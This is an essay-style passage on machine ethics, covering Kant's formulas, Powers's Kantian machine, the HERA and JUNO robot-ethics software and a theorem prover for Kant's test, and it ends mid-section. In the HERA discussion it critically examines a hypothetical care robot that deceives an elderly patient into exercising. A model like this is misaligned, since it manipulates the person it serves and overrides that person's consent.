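# Kantian ethics in software: whether machines can be moral agents, and how systems that are not can still do harm

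## Kant's test and the idea of programming it

Kantian ethics is the moral theory of Immanuel Kant, an eighteenth-century German philosopher. In this theory, an act is right or wrong because of the principle behind it, regardless of the results. In the field of machine ethics, philosophers and computer scientists try to build machines that can work out what they ought to do. In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers proposed that a computer could test a planned action against Kant's supreme moral rule and return a verdict. Several people have since written programs that attempt this. To judge these programs, a reader needs to know what Kant's rule is and why its readers still disagree about how it works.

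### Maxims and the two formulas

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a man who needs money and can borrow it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he will never do. The man acts on a principle, which Kant calls a maxim: when I believe I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, although I know this will not happen. The maxim includes an act (promising falsely), a purpose (getting money) and, as on most accounts of maxims, the circumstances (being in need). How much detail a maxim should include is a notorious problem, but this simple version is enough here.

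Most "oughts" in ordinary life depend on what somebody wants. If you want a loan, for example, you ought to look trustworthy. Kant calls these hypothetical imperatives, and anyone can escape one by giving up the aim. A moral duty binds every rational being regardless of what that being wants, so Kant calls the rule behind it a categorical imperative. He reasons that a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's particular aims can contain only the form of a law, something valid for everybody. From this he derives the formula of universal law: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a law for everyone.

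To apply the formula, Kant has the borrower imagine his maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money makes promises they do not mean to keep. Nobody would then believe a promise to repay. Lenders would laugh at it as "vain pretense", and the borrower would get nothing. His maxim cannot be a universal law, so he must not act on it. Kant adds that people who act on such a maxim anyway do not really will that everyone should do the same. They want the opposite rule to stay in force for others and allow themselves an exception.

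*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) warns against reading "can will" in Kant's test as "would want", which would turn the test into a Golden Rule. John Stuart Mill made a related complaint in the nineteenth century, that Kant shows only that the results of everyone's behaving badly would be unpleasant. If Mill were right, a programmer could simulate the universalised world, score it for misery and call the output Kantian, but the program would be utilitarian. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) points out why Kant cannot accept this shortcut. The shortcut works only if rational beings are by definition opposed to bad consequences, which assumes the kind of link between reason and morality that Kant is trying to prove.

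A maxim can fail Kant's test in two ways. The false promise produces what commentators call a contradiction in conception, because nobody can coherently think of it as a universal law. Suppose the man asks a prosperous friend for help instead, and the friend's maxim is never to help anyone. Kant concedes that the human race could carry on under that law. But the friend will sometimes need help too, and by willing the law he would deprive himself of it. This is a contradiction in the will, because a rational person can conceive of such a world but cannot will it.

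Kant attaches a different kind of duty to each of the two failures. A contradiction in conception marks a strict or perfect duty, such as not making false promises, which allows no exceptions to suit a person's inclinations. A contradiction in the will marks a wide or imperfect duty, such as helping others, which leaves room for judgement about how much to do and for whom. (Kant's later division of duties is more intricate, as Korsgaard notes, but this one is enough to follow the programs.) A machine can report a breach of a perfect duty simply as "forbidden", but it is less clear what it should report for a duty to help people to some extent, at some times.

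Kant also gives a second version of the rule, the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because every borrower uses a lender as a means, and this is fine when both are honest and know the terms. But a lender deceived by a false promise hands over his money expecting a repayment that will never come. In Kant's account, he cannot possibly agree to how the borrower is treating him or share the purpose of the act.

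Kant regards the two formulas as versions of one principle, and they agree on the false promise, but they would need quite different software. To apply the formula of universal law, a program needs a way to work out what happens when everybody does the same thing. To apply the formula of humanity, it needs to represent who is affected by an act and what role each person plays in the plan.

### What kind of contradiction?

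Kant says that the false promiser's maxim would contradict itself. Korsgaard sorts interpretations of this "contradiction" into three kinds and suspects that Kant never noticed the differences between them, which are hard to see in his example of the loan.

On the logical reading, universal false promising would destroy the practice of promising, just as universal forgery would destroy a currency. The universalised world would then contain a man making a promise to repay and also contain no such thing as a promise to repay. This reading appeals to people who use theorem provers, because the software can find contradictions of this kind. But it fails for acts that don't depend on a practice. Promises exist only because people broadly follow the rules of promising, whereas killing depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of it would make it impossible. Korsgaard's example is a maxim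 of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world where all parents did this would be horrible but easy to conceive. The Kant scholar Paul Dietrichson, who raised a similar case, tried to rule it out as a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replies that this would wrongly put the duty not to murder a child in the same category as the duty to be helpful.

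The teleological reading appeals to natural purposes. Promising exists to create trust and make cooperation possible, and it would be badly suited to that purpose if everyone promised falsely. Instincts can have purposes too, so this reading also applies beyond social practices. Kant argues this way against suicide, saying that self-love exists to further life. But the purpose of promising doesn't give the borrower, who wants cash, an obvious reason to care about it. H. J. Paton, the main defender of the reading, had to add the assumption that such promises are essential to the harmony of human purposes. To program this version of the test, someone would have to supply a list of natural purposes, and that list would already contain most of the morality.

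Korsgaard defends a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on that maxim. The borrower makes a false promise to get money, but in a world where everyone in his position did the same, the promise would get him none. He wills the end while also willing a world in which his means to it is useless.

Korsgaard uses Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives to argue that this is a contradiction and not just bad luck. Kant holds that willing an end differs from wishing for it, because to will an end is to think of yourself as the cause that will bring it about. A cause works through means, so willing the end already includes willing the means. A person who wills the end and also wills that the means should fail therefore contradicts himself, in the sense of contradiction that applies to practical reasoning. On this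 account, the test identifies acts that work only because most people don't do them, such as lying to get a loan, which succeeds because other people are honest.

The practical reading answers two old objections well. Hegel argued that the test is empty because a world without property or deposits (or promises) involves no contradiction, so Kant must be assuming that such things ought to exist. But the borrower needs promises to exist, since he is about to use one. F. H. Bradley argued that the test is too strict. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so charity would fail the test. On the practical reading, charity passes because its purpose is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty has achieved that. Both replies require the maxim to state the purpose of the action.

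The practical reading of the formula of universal law has difficulty with violence. Korsgaard considers a man who would murder a rival to get a job. If everyone did this, murder would still remove the rival, but the murderer could no longer count on staying alive to keep the job, and wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. She admits the example sounds silly, and the reasoning does seem to avoid what is wrong with murder. Killing out of hatred or revenge is a harder case, because the killer wants only an immediate result, which he could still get if everyone acted the same way. For the same reason, the test fails to rule out suicide to escape misery. Korsgaard says the formula of humanity handles these cases without difficulty, but a program that contains only the formula of universal law, and faithfully implements the practical reading, will not rule out such suicides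 or killings from hatred or revenge.

Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, offers a later alternative to Korsgaard's reading. She argues that commentators misidentify the contradiction because they leave out the words "at the same time" from the formula. On her reading, the borrower has to will at the same time that the maxim be his own and that it be a law for everyone. Under such a law, nobody could get money by false promises, so he wills both that he get money this way and that there be a law under which no one does. This is an ordinary logical contradiction, A and not-A, and it doesn't require a special practical sense of the word. It is therefore easier for a logician to formalize than Korsgaard's version, although it still depends on the same knowledge about the world, that lenders stop believing promises once everyone lies.

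Most people who have tried to program Kant's test have used Korsgaard's practical reading. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, adopted it, and so did Olson, on the ground that it deals with violent acts without adding a second kind of contradiction or assuming natural purposes. Olson's example is murder for money, which fails the test because everyone else would murder you for the same money. The practical reading can handle violence of that sort, but not violence done for revenge.

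### A verdict, an agent and a harm

Suppose someone types the maxim about the loan into a program, and it correctly prints "forbidden". This raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a program can compute Kantian verdicts reliably, including for cases its author did not have in mind. The second is whether that ability would make it a moral agent, meaning a being that can be bound by duties and held responsible for what it does. The third is whether something must be a moral agent to do harm.

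A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, is in effect hopeful about the verdicts, arguing for using Kant to align AI systems, but grants that these systems are not moral agents. Kant's remarks on machines suggest that he would have agreed about agency. As for harm, the lender loses money whether a man in distress made the false promise or a script sent it to ten thousand lenders overnight. The script is a "non-agent", a term that covers anything that is not a moral agent, including systems that plan and choose and that their makers sell as "AI agents".

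The word "agent" causes trouble here, and the best-known classification in machine ethics uses it generously. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following:

- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount, checks that the funds are there and often limits what a customer can withdraw in a day.
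- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information, apply general principles to varied situations and resolve conflicts between them. Moor's example is fictional: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult their three laws before acting.
- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the model.

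Moor also describes harmful counterparts to the weaker kinds of ethical agent. He imagines a program with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits and so treated dates after 2000 as earlier than those in the 1990s. The program did good work until the century turned and harm afterwards, though its code had not changed. A home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam is an implicit unethical agent, because the harmful behavior is built in. Neither machine does any moral reasoning, so Moor's examples show that a system can do harm without it.

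Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that one system may belong to several kinds and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. He wants the field to aim for explicit agents because he thinks full ones are too much to hope for and implicit ones too little. He answers the worry that machines lack consciousness by pointing out that a chess program lacks it too and still plays good chess. This is a reasonable argument about a machine's verdicts but a weaker one about its agency, because a chess move is good or bad whatever lies behind it, while for Kant the moral worth of an act depends on its motive. Moor also describes explicit agents as acting "from" ethics and not merely according to it. Kant draws nearly the same distinction between acting from duty and acting in conformity with it, and a Kantian would want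 an argument before accepting that a machine can act from duty.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further by arguing that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. We can identify where responsibility lies without settling how to use the word "agent". Only Moor's full ethical agents are moral agents in the sense given above. The watch and the cash machine are non-agents, and so is a program that only runs Kant's test, however good its verdicts.

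### Powers and his three designs

Moor's classification first appeared in a 2006 issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. *Prospects for a Kantian machine* (Powers, 2006), which proposed such a machine, appeared in the same issue and was later reprinted in a book on machine ethics. Powers started with Kant because a theory built on rules produces duties, or rules for action, and Powers thought a computer could handle rules. The formula of universal law also looks like a procedure that takes a maxim and returns a verdict.

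Utilitarianism is also computable in principle. One adds up the expected benefit to everyone an action affects and picks the action with the largest total. A program called JEREMY did roughly this for pleasure. Unlike a consistency test, however, this method needs a number for each person's pleasure. Powers asked only whether a machine could show "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and he thought it no insult if that was all it managed, since many humans may do no better.

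He considered three ways in which the categorical imperative might work inside a machine, each with its own kind of logic.

Under **mere consistency**, the machine deduces what to do directly from facts. The natural tool is deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Each operator can be defined in terms of the others, so an act is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, and permitted when it is not forbidden. A year before the proposal, Powers (2005) had described in *Deontological Machine Ethics* how a consistency test on the maxim could sort actions into these three categories.

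In Kant's loan example, the universalised maxim is "everyone who needs money makes a false promise to repay", which does not contradict itself. A machine will find a contradiction only if it is also told that lenders notice widespread lying, that they then stop believing promises, and that nobody lends on a promise he does not believe. Powers warned that the test may therefore be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that contradict themselves on their face. He suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. This helps, but the verdict then depends on what the programmer adds. Adding facts about lenders is fair. But if the programmer adds "promises ought to be kept", the machine will return the right verdict because the programmer supplied the answer, and Hegel's complaint about hidden assumptions will be true of the software even if it was wrong about Kant.

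**Commonsense practical reasoning.** The facts about lenders are not exceptionless laws. Lenders usually believe a promise, unless something makes them suspicious. Classical logic is poor at "unless". It is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. In a non-monotonic logic it can, and Powers looked to the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, give the general form of such a rule in a related programming language:

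H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

H holds if the first group of conditions is true and the machine can safely assume that the second group is false. A rule for the loan might be:

believed ← promised, not distrusted

In the actual world, nothing shows that the lender distrusts this borrower, so the machine infers that the lender believes the promise. In the universalised world, everyone in need lies, so the machine derives "distrusted" and withdraws that conclusion. Kant's step from the first world to the second is a case of non-monotonic reasoning, so this design looks much closer than plain deduction to how the borrower reasons.

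Powers counted non-monotonic inference among the challenges. Because one new fact can overturn a conclusion, a maxim that the machine has passed as permissible may later turn out to be forbidden, or the reverse. Dyoub and colleagues say the defaults in this design capture conditions that defeat a maxim, and they take it as common ground that ethical rules tolerate exceptions. Kant's perfect duties allow no exceptions in favour of inclination. A designer can treat lenders' belief as a default with exceptions, but treating the duty not to deceive them the same way departs from Kant's theory.

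**Coherence.** People who test a maxim usually hold others already, and the new one has to fit with them. Powers compared this to belief revision, the study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it, and cited a 1988 book on the subject by Peter Gärdenfors. If the borrower already holds the maxim of paying his debts, he cannot coherently adopt the false promise too, but coherence alone doesn't determine which one he should keep. The false promise would fit well with a practised swindler's other maxims. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the design includes a procedure for updating the machine's stock of maxims with a new one, but how that update would work is unclear.

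Powers sketched all three designs but produced no working program for any of them. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) reviewed his options in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, but adopted none of them and formalised the formula of humanity instead. Olson quotes them as saying that formalising the formula of universal law was in effect still an open problem, twelve years after Powers wrote. To solve it, a program would have to forbid more than bare contradictions without being given the duties it is meant to find. It would also have to change its verdict when the facts change, and decide which maxim gives way when two conflict.

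## HERA: a program that checks whether people are used merely as means

Lindner and Bentzen, unlike Powers, wrote a working program. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* turns the formula of humanity into a test and adds it to HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library meant for robots. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) had already put several moral theories into the library, partly so that a robot could signal doubt and ask a human when the theories disagreed. They included utilitarianism and the principle of double effect, which accepts harm as a side effect of a good act but never as the means to it. These theories work from numbers attached to outcomes and need no list of people, so the Kantian version had to add one.

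### What goes into a model

Somebody has to describe a situation to HERA before it can return a verdict. Lindner and Bentzen call the description a Kantian causal agency model, and their simplest example is a person who switches on a light to read a book. The model has seven parts:

- The actions are the agent's options, here only pressing the switch. The agent takes exactly one action in any situation.
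- The background facts are conditions outside the agent's control, such as whether the bulb is broken.
- The consequences are the things that may follow: the light is on, and the person can read.
- The structural equations state what each consequence depends on. Here they are "light on := press and not bulb broken" and "can read := light on". They may not run in a circle.
- Each action has a list of goals. The goal of pressing the switch is being able to read.
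- The patients are the people who count morally, including the agent.
- The "affects" relation records which actions and consequences are good or bad for which patients. Being able to read is good for the reader.

Every entry is simply true or false, or good or bad, so the model has no probabilities and no degrees of benefit.

The program then works out causes. One event is a "but-for cause" of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To check this, the program sets the first event to false, keeps the chosen action and the background facts as they were (unless the first event is one of them) and recalculates everything that depends on it. Without the press there is no light and no reading, so the press is a but-for cause of the reading. By this definition every event, including an act, also causes itself.

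An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for that person and none of its goals is bad for them. Lindner and Bentzen give two numbered definitions of treating a person as a means, called narrow and broad here. Under the narrow definition, the act must cause something that both affects the person, for good or ill, and is a cause of one of the act's goals. The broad definition requires only that the act cause something that affects the person.

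The rule itself fits on one line. An act is permissible if and only if, for every patient p:

Means(p) → End(p)

In words, anyone whom the act treats as a means it must also treat as an end.

### Bob's flowers

Bob gives Alice flowers because he wants to please Celia, who will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. The model has one action, giving the flowers, and two consequences, with these equations:

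Alice happy := give flowers

Celia happy := Alice happy

Alice and Celia each benefit from their own happiness. Bob is also a patient, but nothing in the model affects him. Bob's only goal is for Celia to be happy.

Giving Alice the flowers makes her happy. When HERA switches Alice's happiness off, Celia's disappears too, so Alice's happiness is a cause of Bob's goal, Celia's happiness, and the act treats Alice as a means. That goal is good for Celia but does nothing for Alice, so the act does not treat Alice as an end. HERA therefore forbids giving the flowers on either reading.

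If Bob's goals also include "Alice happy" and nothing else changes, HERA permits the act, because one of his goals is now good for Alice and none is bad for her. The flowers are the same, and both women are as happy as before.

Lindner and Bentzen think the original verdict is right and say no other formalised principle can deliver it, since utilitarianism and double effect would both let Bob go ahead. They also admit that the rule is demanding. A passenger must count the taxi driver's earnings among the goals of the ride, and someone fighting off a murderer must have the murderer's staying out of jail as a goal. Most readers of Kant would find this odd. Unlike the deceived lender, the taxi driver can and does agree to how the passenger is treating him, whatever the passenger's goals are. HERA doesn't represent agreement, so it has to rely on a list of benefits instead.

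### The trolley

A runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one other person. In the model, each of the five survives if the agent pulls the lever, and the sixth person survives if the agent does not pull it. Survival is good for each person and death is bad. The goals of pulling the lever are the survival of each of the first five.

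On the narrow reading, the program tests whether the sixth person's death helps to bring about a goal. It removes the death from the model while keeping the lever pulled. The five still survive, because in the model's equations their survival depends only on the lever. The death is therefore a side effect, so pulling the lever does not treat the sixth person as a means, and HERA permits it.

On the broad reading, the death matters simply because pulling the lever causes it. The act therefore treats the sixth person as a means, and because none of its goals is good for him, HERA forbids it. Lindner and Bentzen consider the narrow reading closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and the broad one closer to what some people expect from a Kantian. They leave the choice to whoever builds the model, so HERA's verdict on the best-known case in the field depends on which reading that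 person chooses.

Doing nothing passes on both readings, partly because HERA models by convention never treat refraining as a cause. Lindner and Möllney explain in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that refraining has its own variable, which never appears in a structural equation.

### Failing to help

The convention matters more when Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain. The equation is "drown := accident and not rescue". The goal of rescuing is that she does not drown, and refraining has no goals. HERA permits both, since Bob is not using Alice for anything when he refrains.

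The modeller could instead have written "drown := accident and refrain". The two equations agree in every situation the model allows, because Bob must do one or the other. But the new equation makes refraining a but-for cause of the drowning, so the broad reading forbids it. The modeller's choice of equation therefore decides whether letting someone die counts as causing the death in the model, a question philosophers have long debated.

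Lindner and Bentzen instead add a rule they call the meritorious principle, which requires the agent to choose a permissible action whose goals are good for the most patients. Bob must then rescue Alice. This is the right answer, but the rule turns a duty that Kant left open into a maximising one. Bob may never choose an option that helps one person if another permissible option would help two. On the narrow reading, the rule also makes pulling compulsory in the trolley case, because both options are permissible and pulling aims to benefit five people, while refraining aims to benefit nobody.

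Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that neither rule can handle Kant's example of neglected talent, and they leave the case unsolved. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy himself. He uses nobody, and the count is a tie because enjoying life and making art each benefit one person, Bob. The modeller could break the tie by adding an audience who would enjoy the paintings. The program would then reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Kant presents developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

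### Harming people for their own good

Two further cases also have one action, one consequence and one patient. In the first, Bob is in such pain that he wants to kill himself, and the goal of the act is for him to be dead. The suicide affects Bob and causes the goal, so it treats him as a means. The goal is not good for him, because he will no longer exist to benefit from it, so HERA forbids the act. In the second, Bob has his leg amputated to survive. The amputation is bad for him, but its goal, survival, is good for him, so HERA permits it.

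The verdicts differ because the modeller has entered survival, but not death, as good for Bob. Someone who believes that death can benefit a person in unbearable pain would add that entry, and HERA would permit the suicide. Korsgaard expected the formula of humanity to deal with suicide easily, but HERA's verdict depends on what the modeller counts as good for Bob.

The amputation also shows that the test accepts harmful means to a person's own benefit, which double effect, applied strictly, never does. This is sensible for surgery but not for deception. In one of the original HERA examples, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't start exercising. The lie works, and he gets healthier. Double effect forbids the lie because it uses something bad, his false belief, to bring about something good. But if we enter the false belief as bad for Mr Smith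 and his health as both good for him and the goal, the lie passes the Kantian rule, because it treats him as an end as well as a means. Kant would have rejected it, because a man who is being lied to cannot agree to the plan, even if it improves his health.

Lindner and Bentzen partly answer this kind of complaint. They describe the paper as a rational reconstruction and say their aim is "not to get close to a correct interpretation of Kant" but to contribute something useful to machine ethics. They want people to use the theory to compare views on delicate cases, and HERA works well for that because anyone who disagrees with a verdict can find the entry responsible. But they also want robots such as self-driving cars and care robots to make moral judgements automatically. The method seems less well suited to that purpose, since a care robot can pass its Kantian test while lying to patients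 for their own good.

### How much the modeller decides

Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that a verdict depends on how someone models the situation as well as on the moral principle. Their example is a different HERA rule, based only on whether an act is bad in itself. It permits pulling the lever, although many textbooks say that an ethics of duty forbids it. The modeller can get the textbook answer just by scoring the pulling itself as bad.

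The same thing happens in a later project that is closer to a working machine. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues put HERA inside JUNO, a program for controlling a smart home. When the children are noisy, the house can switch on a games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian version does this if a parent wants to wrap Christmas presents but not if the parent wants to watch television, because the model lists the wrapping as good for the children and the television as no benefit to them. The researchers concede in a footnote that one could argue with this assumption. The children might benefit, for example, if an hour of television put the parent in a better mood.

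*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes how even careful modellers built a JUNO house that would not evacuate people from a fire. The house was applying the principle of double effect, not the Kantian rule. Its developers had scored having the lights on at minus one, because it uses electricity, and people's safety at plus ten. In the dark, people could leave only if the lights were on, so the lights were a slightly bad means to a very good end, which double effect forbids. The developers had not expected this and at first could not agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later effect of the lights, which takes it off the causal path to the exit. The Kantian rule ignores such scores and would not have failed in this way, but its verdicts depend just as much on where each item is placed in the causal chain. Dennis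 and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model, since they could easily miss a detail like this.

The Kantian test also misses some harms because of how it defines causes and patients. An agent uses only people it knowingly affects, so an act can never fail because of someone who isn't listed as affected. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge another gap, which comes from relying on but-for causes. If someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death, so the shooting passes if his death is the only harm in the model.

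Most of the contested moral judgement, then, happens before the program runs. The program only checks whether the act uses anyone without including them in its goals. That check is trivial for Bob and his flowers but could be useful for a plan with many steps and many people. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes how to extend the approach from single actions to whole plans. A robot still could not apply it alone in an unfamiliar place. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that a human has to build HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change.

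### Could a machine restate its goals?

The flowers became permissible when "Alice happy" was added to the list of goals. This is partly right, since a man who wants to please both women acts on a different maxim from one who is using Alice to please Celia. But the program checks only whether a goal is listed, not whether the man actually has it.

The problem is worse in the formal definitions than the flowers example suggests. To decide whether an act treats someone as an end, HERA checks that one of the act's listed goals would be good for that person, but not that the act will achieve that goal. On the broad reading, for example, HERA forbids pulling the lever in the trolley case. If we add "the sixth person survives" to the goals of pulling, it becomes permissible, because one goal is now good for him and none is bad for him, even though the trolley will still kill him. Lindner and Bentzen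 write that an action's goals are among its consequences, which would rule this out, but their formal definition does not require it.

JUNO closes this gap by inferring the goals of each action, though Dennis and colleagues had it do so because users had difficulty specifying them. The designer writes one standing list of goals for the whole system, and an item on it counts as a goal of an action only if the action causes it. The sixth person's survival would no longer qualify. But if the standing list includes everybody's happiness, Bob's giving Alice flowers always passes the test, whatever his real aim, because the flowers do make her happy. The inference rules out false goals, but it can't distinguish wanting to please Alice from merely knowing that she will be pleased.

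A better test of whether a machine has a goal would be whether the goal affects what the machine does. If Bob would send the flowers even when they upset Alice, as long as Celia enjoyed seeing them, then Alice's happiness is not his goal. JUNO's Kantian version would do badly on this test. The Kantian rule can only rule options out, and on a quiet evening it does not rank turning on the lights above evacuating the house. Dennis and colleagues therefore used a utilitarian calculation, with a separate set of scores, to choose among the remaining options, so the goals that the Kantian check examines need not be the reasons the house acts.

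### How people respond

Lindner and Bentzen planned to find out whether people see Kantian reasoning as appropriate in a social robot. The related experiments used Immanuel, a talking robot head built to run HERA. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), Immanuel argued with people about whether a lie was permissible. Participants who leaned towards utilitarianism began more certain of their view than those who leaned towards duties, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. Both groups included people who defended lying and people who condemned it.

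Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had Immanuel tell 30 students about decisions that other robots had made in four dilemmas, while an experimenter secretly controlled the head. The students rated how much blame each robot deserved. If the median ratings (out of 100 for each dilemma) are added up, a robot that always took the utilitarian option would get 215 points of blame, and one that followed familiar rules such as "do not lie" would get 60. Most of the gap came from two everyday cases, one about a child watching a forbidden film and one about keeping a cashier's mistaken change for charity. Sixteen of the 30 students wanted the robot to tell the lie to Mr Smith. The comparison did not include HERA's Kantian rule, so it gives only indirect evidence about how people would react to that rule's verdicts.

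Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, let users suggest changes to a robot's plan and see how the ethics of the two versions compared. Their user study suggests that this helped people understand the robot's principles. Lindner and Möllney, who had earlier programmed HERA to extract reasons for its verdicts, doubt that such reasons are always the right ones to give. They borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you does no harm" may correctly explain why the visit is permissible, but the friend would rather hear that the visitor cares.

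## Singh's theorem prover: lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Lindner and Bentzen formalised Kant's formula of humanity but not his formula of universal law, which Singh took up in a bachelor's thesis at Harvard in 2022 and a conference paper that September. Her program takes a maxim and some background facts and tries to prove a theorem about the maxim, such as "this maxim is prohibited". It can list the facts used in each proof. She considers this a major advantage over systems that learn moral judgements from examples, because those systems often cannot explain their answers.

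### Obligations in a context

The program reasons in a dyadic deontic logic, in which every obligation comes with a context. O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed this logic for duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty. For example, a borrower ought to repay his loan, and if he won't, he ought to warn the lender. Such pairs of duties produce paradoxes in simpler deontic logics, but not in this one, according to *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018).

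The logic uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A context is a set of worlds, and a function called "ob" lists what is obligatory in each context. This function has to meet several conditions:

- Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- If several things are obligatory in a context and it is possible to do them all there, then doing them all is obligatory.
- An obligation carries over to a narrower context as long as it is still possible to meet it there.

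These conditions constrain how obligations fit together, but they don't tell anyone whether lying is wrong. Singh adds Kant's rule to do that.

Singh also offers the logic as an answer to Powers's worry that new facts can overturn a verdict, since an obligation can lapse when the context changes. But Powers also needed to express facts with exceptions, such as that lenders usually believe promises, and Singh writes such facts as strict rules.

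Isabelle/HOL is a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), a general mathematical language. Benzmüller and colleagues translated Carmo and Jones's logic into HOL. They proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL, so Isabelle's existing tools also work for questions about obligation.

People trust Isabelle's proofs because every proof has to pass through a small core of about 2,500 lines of code, according to Diekmann's (2023) *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, a German introduction to Isabelle that uses Kant as its example. Outside provers with hundreds of thousands of lines can search for a proof, but Isabelle accepts what they find only if the core can replay it. A companion tool called Nitpick tries to refute statements by searching for small models in which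 they are false.

### From a maxim to an axiom

Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. For the loan, C is being short of money, A is making a false promise to repay, and G is having some easy money. Four definitions follow, for a person s:

- **Willing.** In every world, C → A(s). Whenever the circumstances hold, s does the act.
- **Effective.** In every world, s wills the maxim if and only if G is true.
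- **Not universalisable.** In every world, if everyone wills the maxim, then it is not effective for s.
- **Well-formed.** In every world, ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)). The symbol ¬ means "not", and the intention is that the circumstances should not already contain the goal or the act.

The formula of universal law then becomes an axiom. If a maxim is well-formed but not universalisable for a person, it is prohibited for that person in every world.

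The definitions are meant to capture Korsgaard's practical contradiction. In the universalised world, the borrower still wills his maxim but gets no money, so the maxim is not effective and the axiom prohibits it.

"Effective" is the weakest of the four as a translation of Korsgaard, because it depends only on whether the maxim and the goal are true in the same worlds. Suppose that in one world the borrower needs money but makes no promise, and an aunt gives them the cash. The goal is then true without the maxim, so the maxim counts as ineffective for a reason that has nothing to do with promises. Olson, who builds on this work, adds explicit causal laws to express what the definition leaves out.

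Singh added the requirement that maxims be well-formed after discovering that the axiom is inconsistent without it. Her example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The inconsistency probably arises because anyone in those circumstances is already doing the act and so cannot avoid willing the maxim. A ban on it would demand the impossible, which Carmo and Jones's logic excludes. Singh regards this as a small philosophical discovery, because a maxim of this form could never guide action.

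### Lies and jokes

Some critics argue that Kant's ban on lying would also cover jokes. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, answers by asking, as she does about the loan, whether everyone could use this act to achieve this purpose. Lies usually work by deceiving, and they would stop deceiving if everyone told them. A joke is meant to amuse, and it can do this even if everybody knows the story is false, so everyone could tell false stories as jokes without defeating their purpose.

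Singh builds this contrast into her definitions of a lie and a joke. In both, the act is knowingly uttering a falsehood, but only the goal of a lie requires someone to believe the falsehood. She calls these definitions thin because the first does not mention the liar's intent and the second does not mention humour.

Each proof also assumes that the maxim is well-formed for everyone, that its circumstances hold in every world, and that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it (the "convention of trust"). From these assumptions, Isabelle proves that the lie is prohibited and the joke is permissible, as Korsgaard argued.

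### The murderer at the door

In an essay of 1797, Kant considers a murderer who asks whether your friend, whom he intends to kill, is in your house. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, summarises Kant's answer as saying that if you have to reply, you must tell the truth, even when only a lie might save your friend. Kant adds that a liar can be to blame for what follows. If you say your friend is out, and he has in fact slipped out and meets the murderer in the street, you may justly be accused of causing his death. Commentators have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

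Kant also discussed the case in his reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had argued that a murderer has no right to the truth. Dyoub and colleagues mention a program, earlier than Singh's, that formalised Kant's imperative and Constant's objection in answer set programming, a non-monotonic kind of logic programming.

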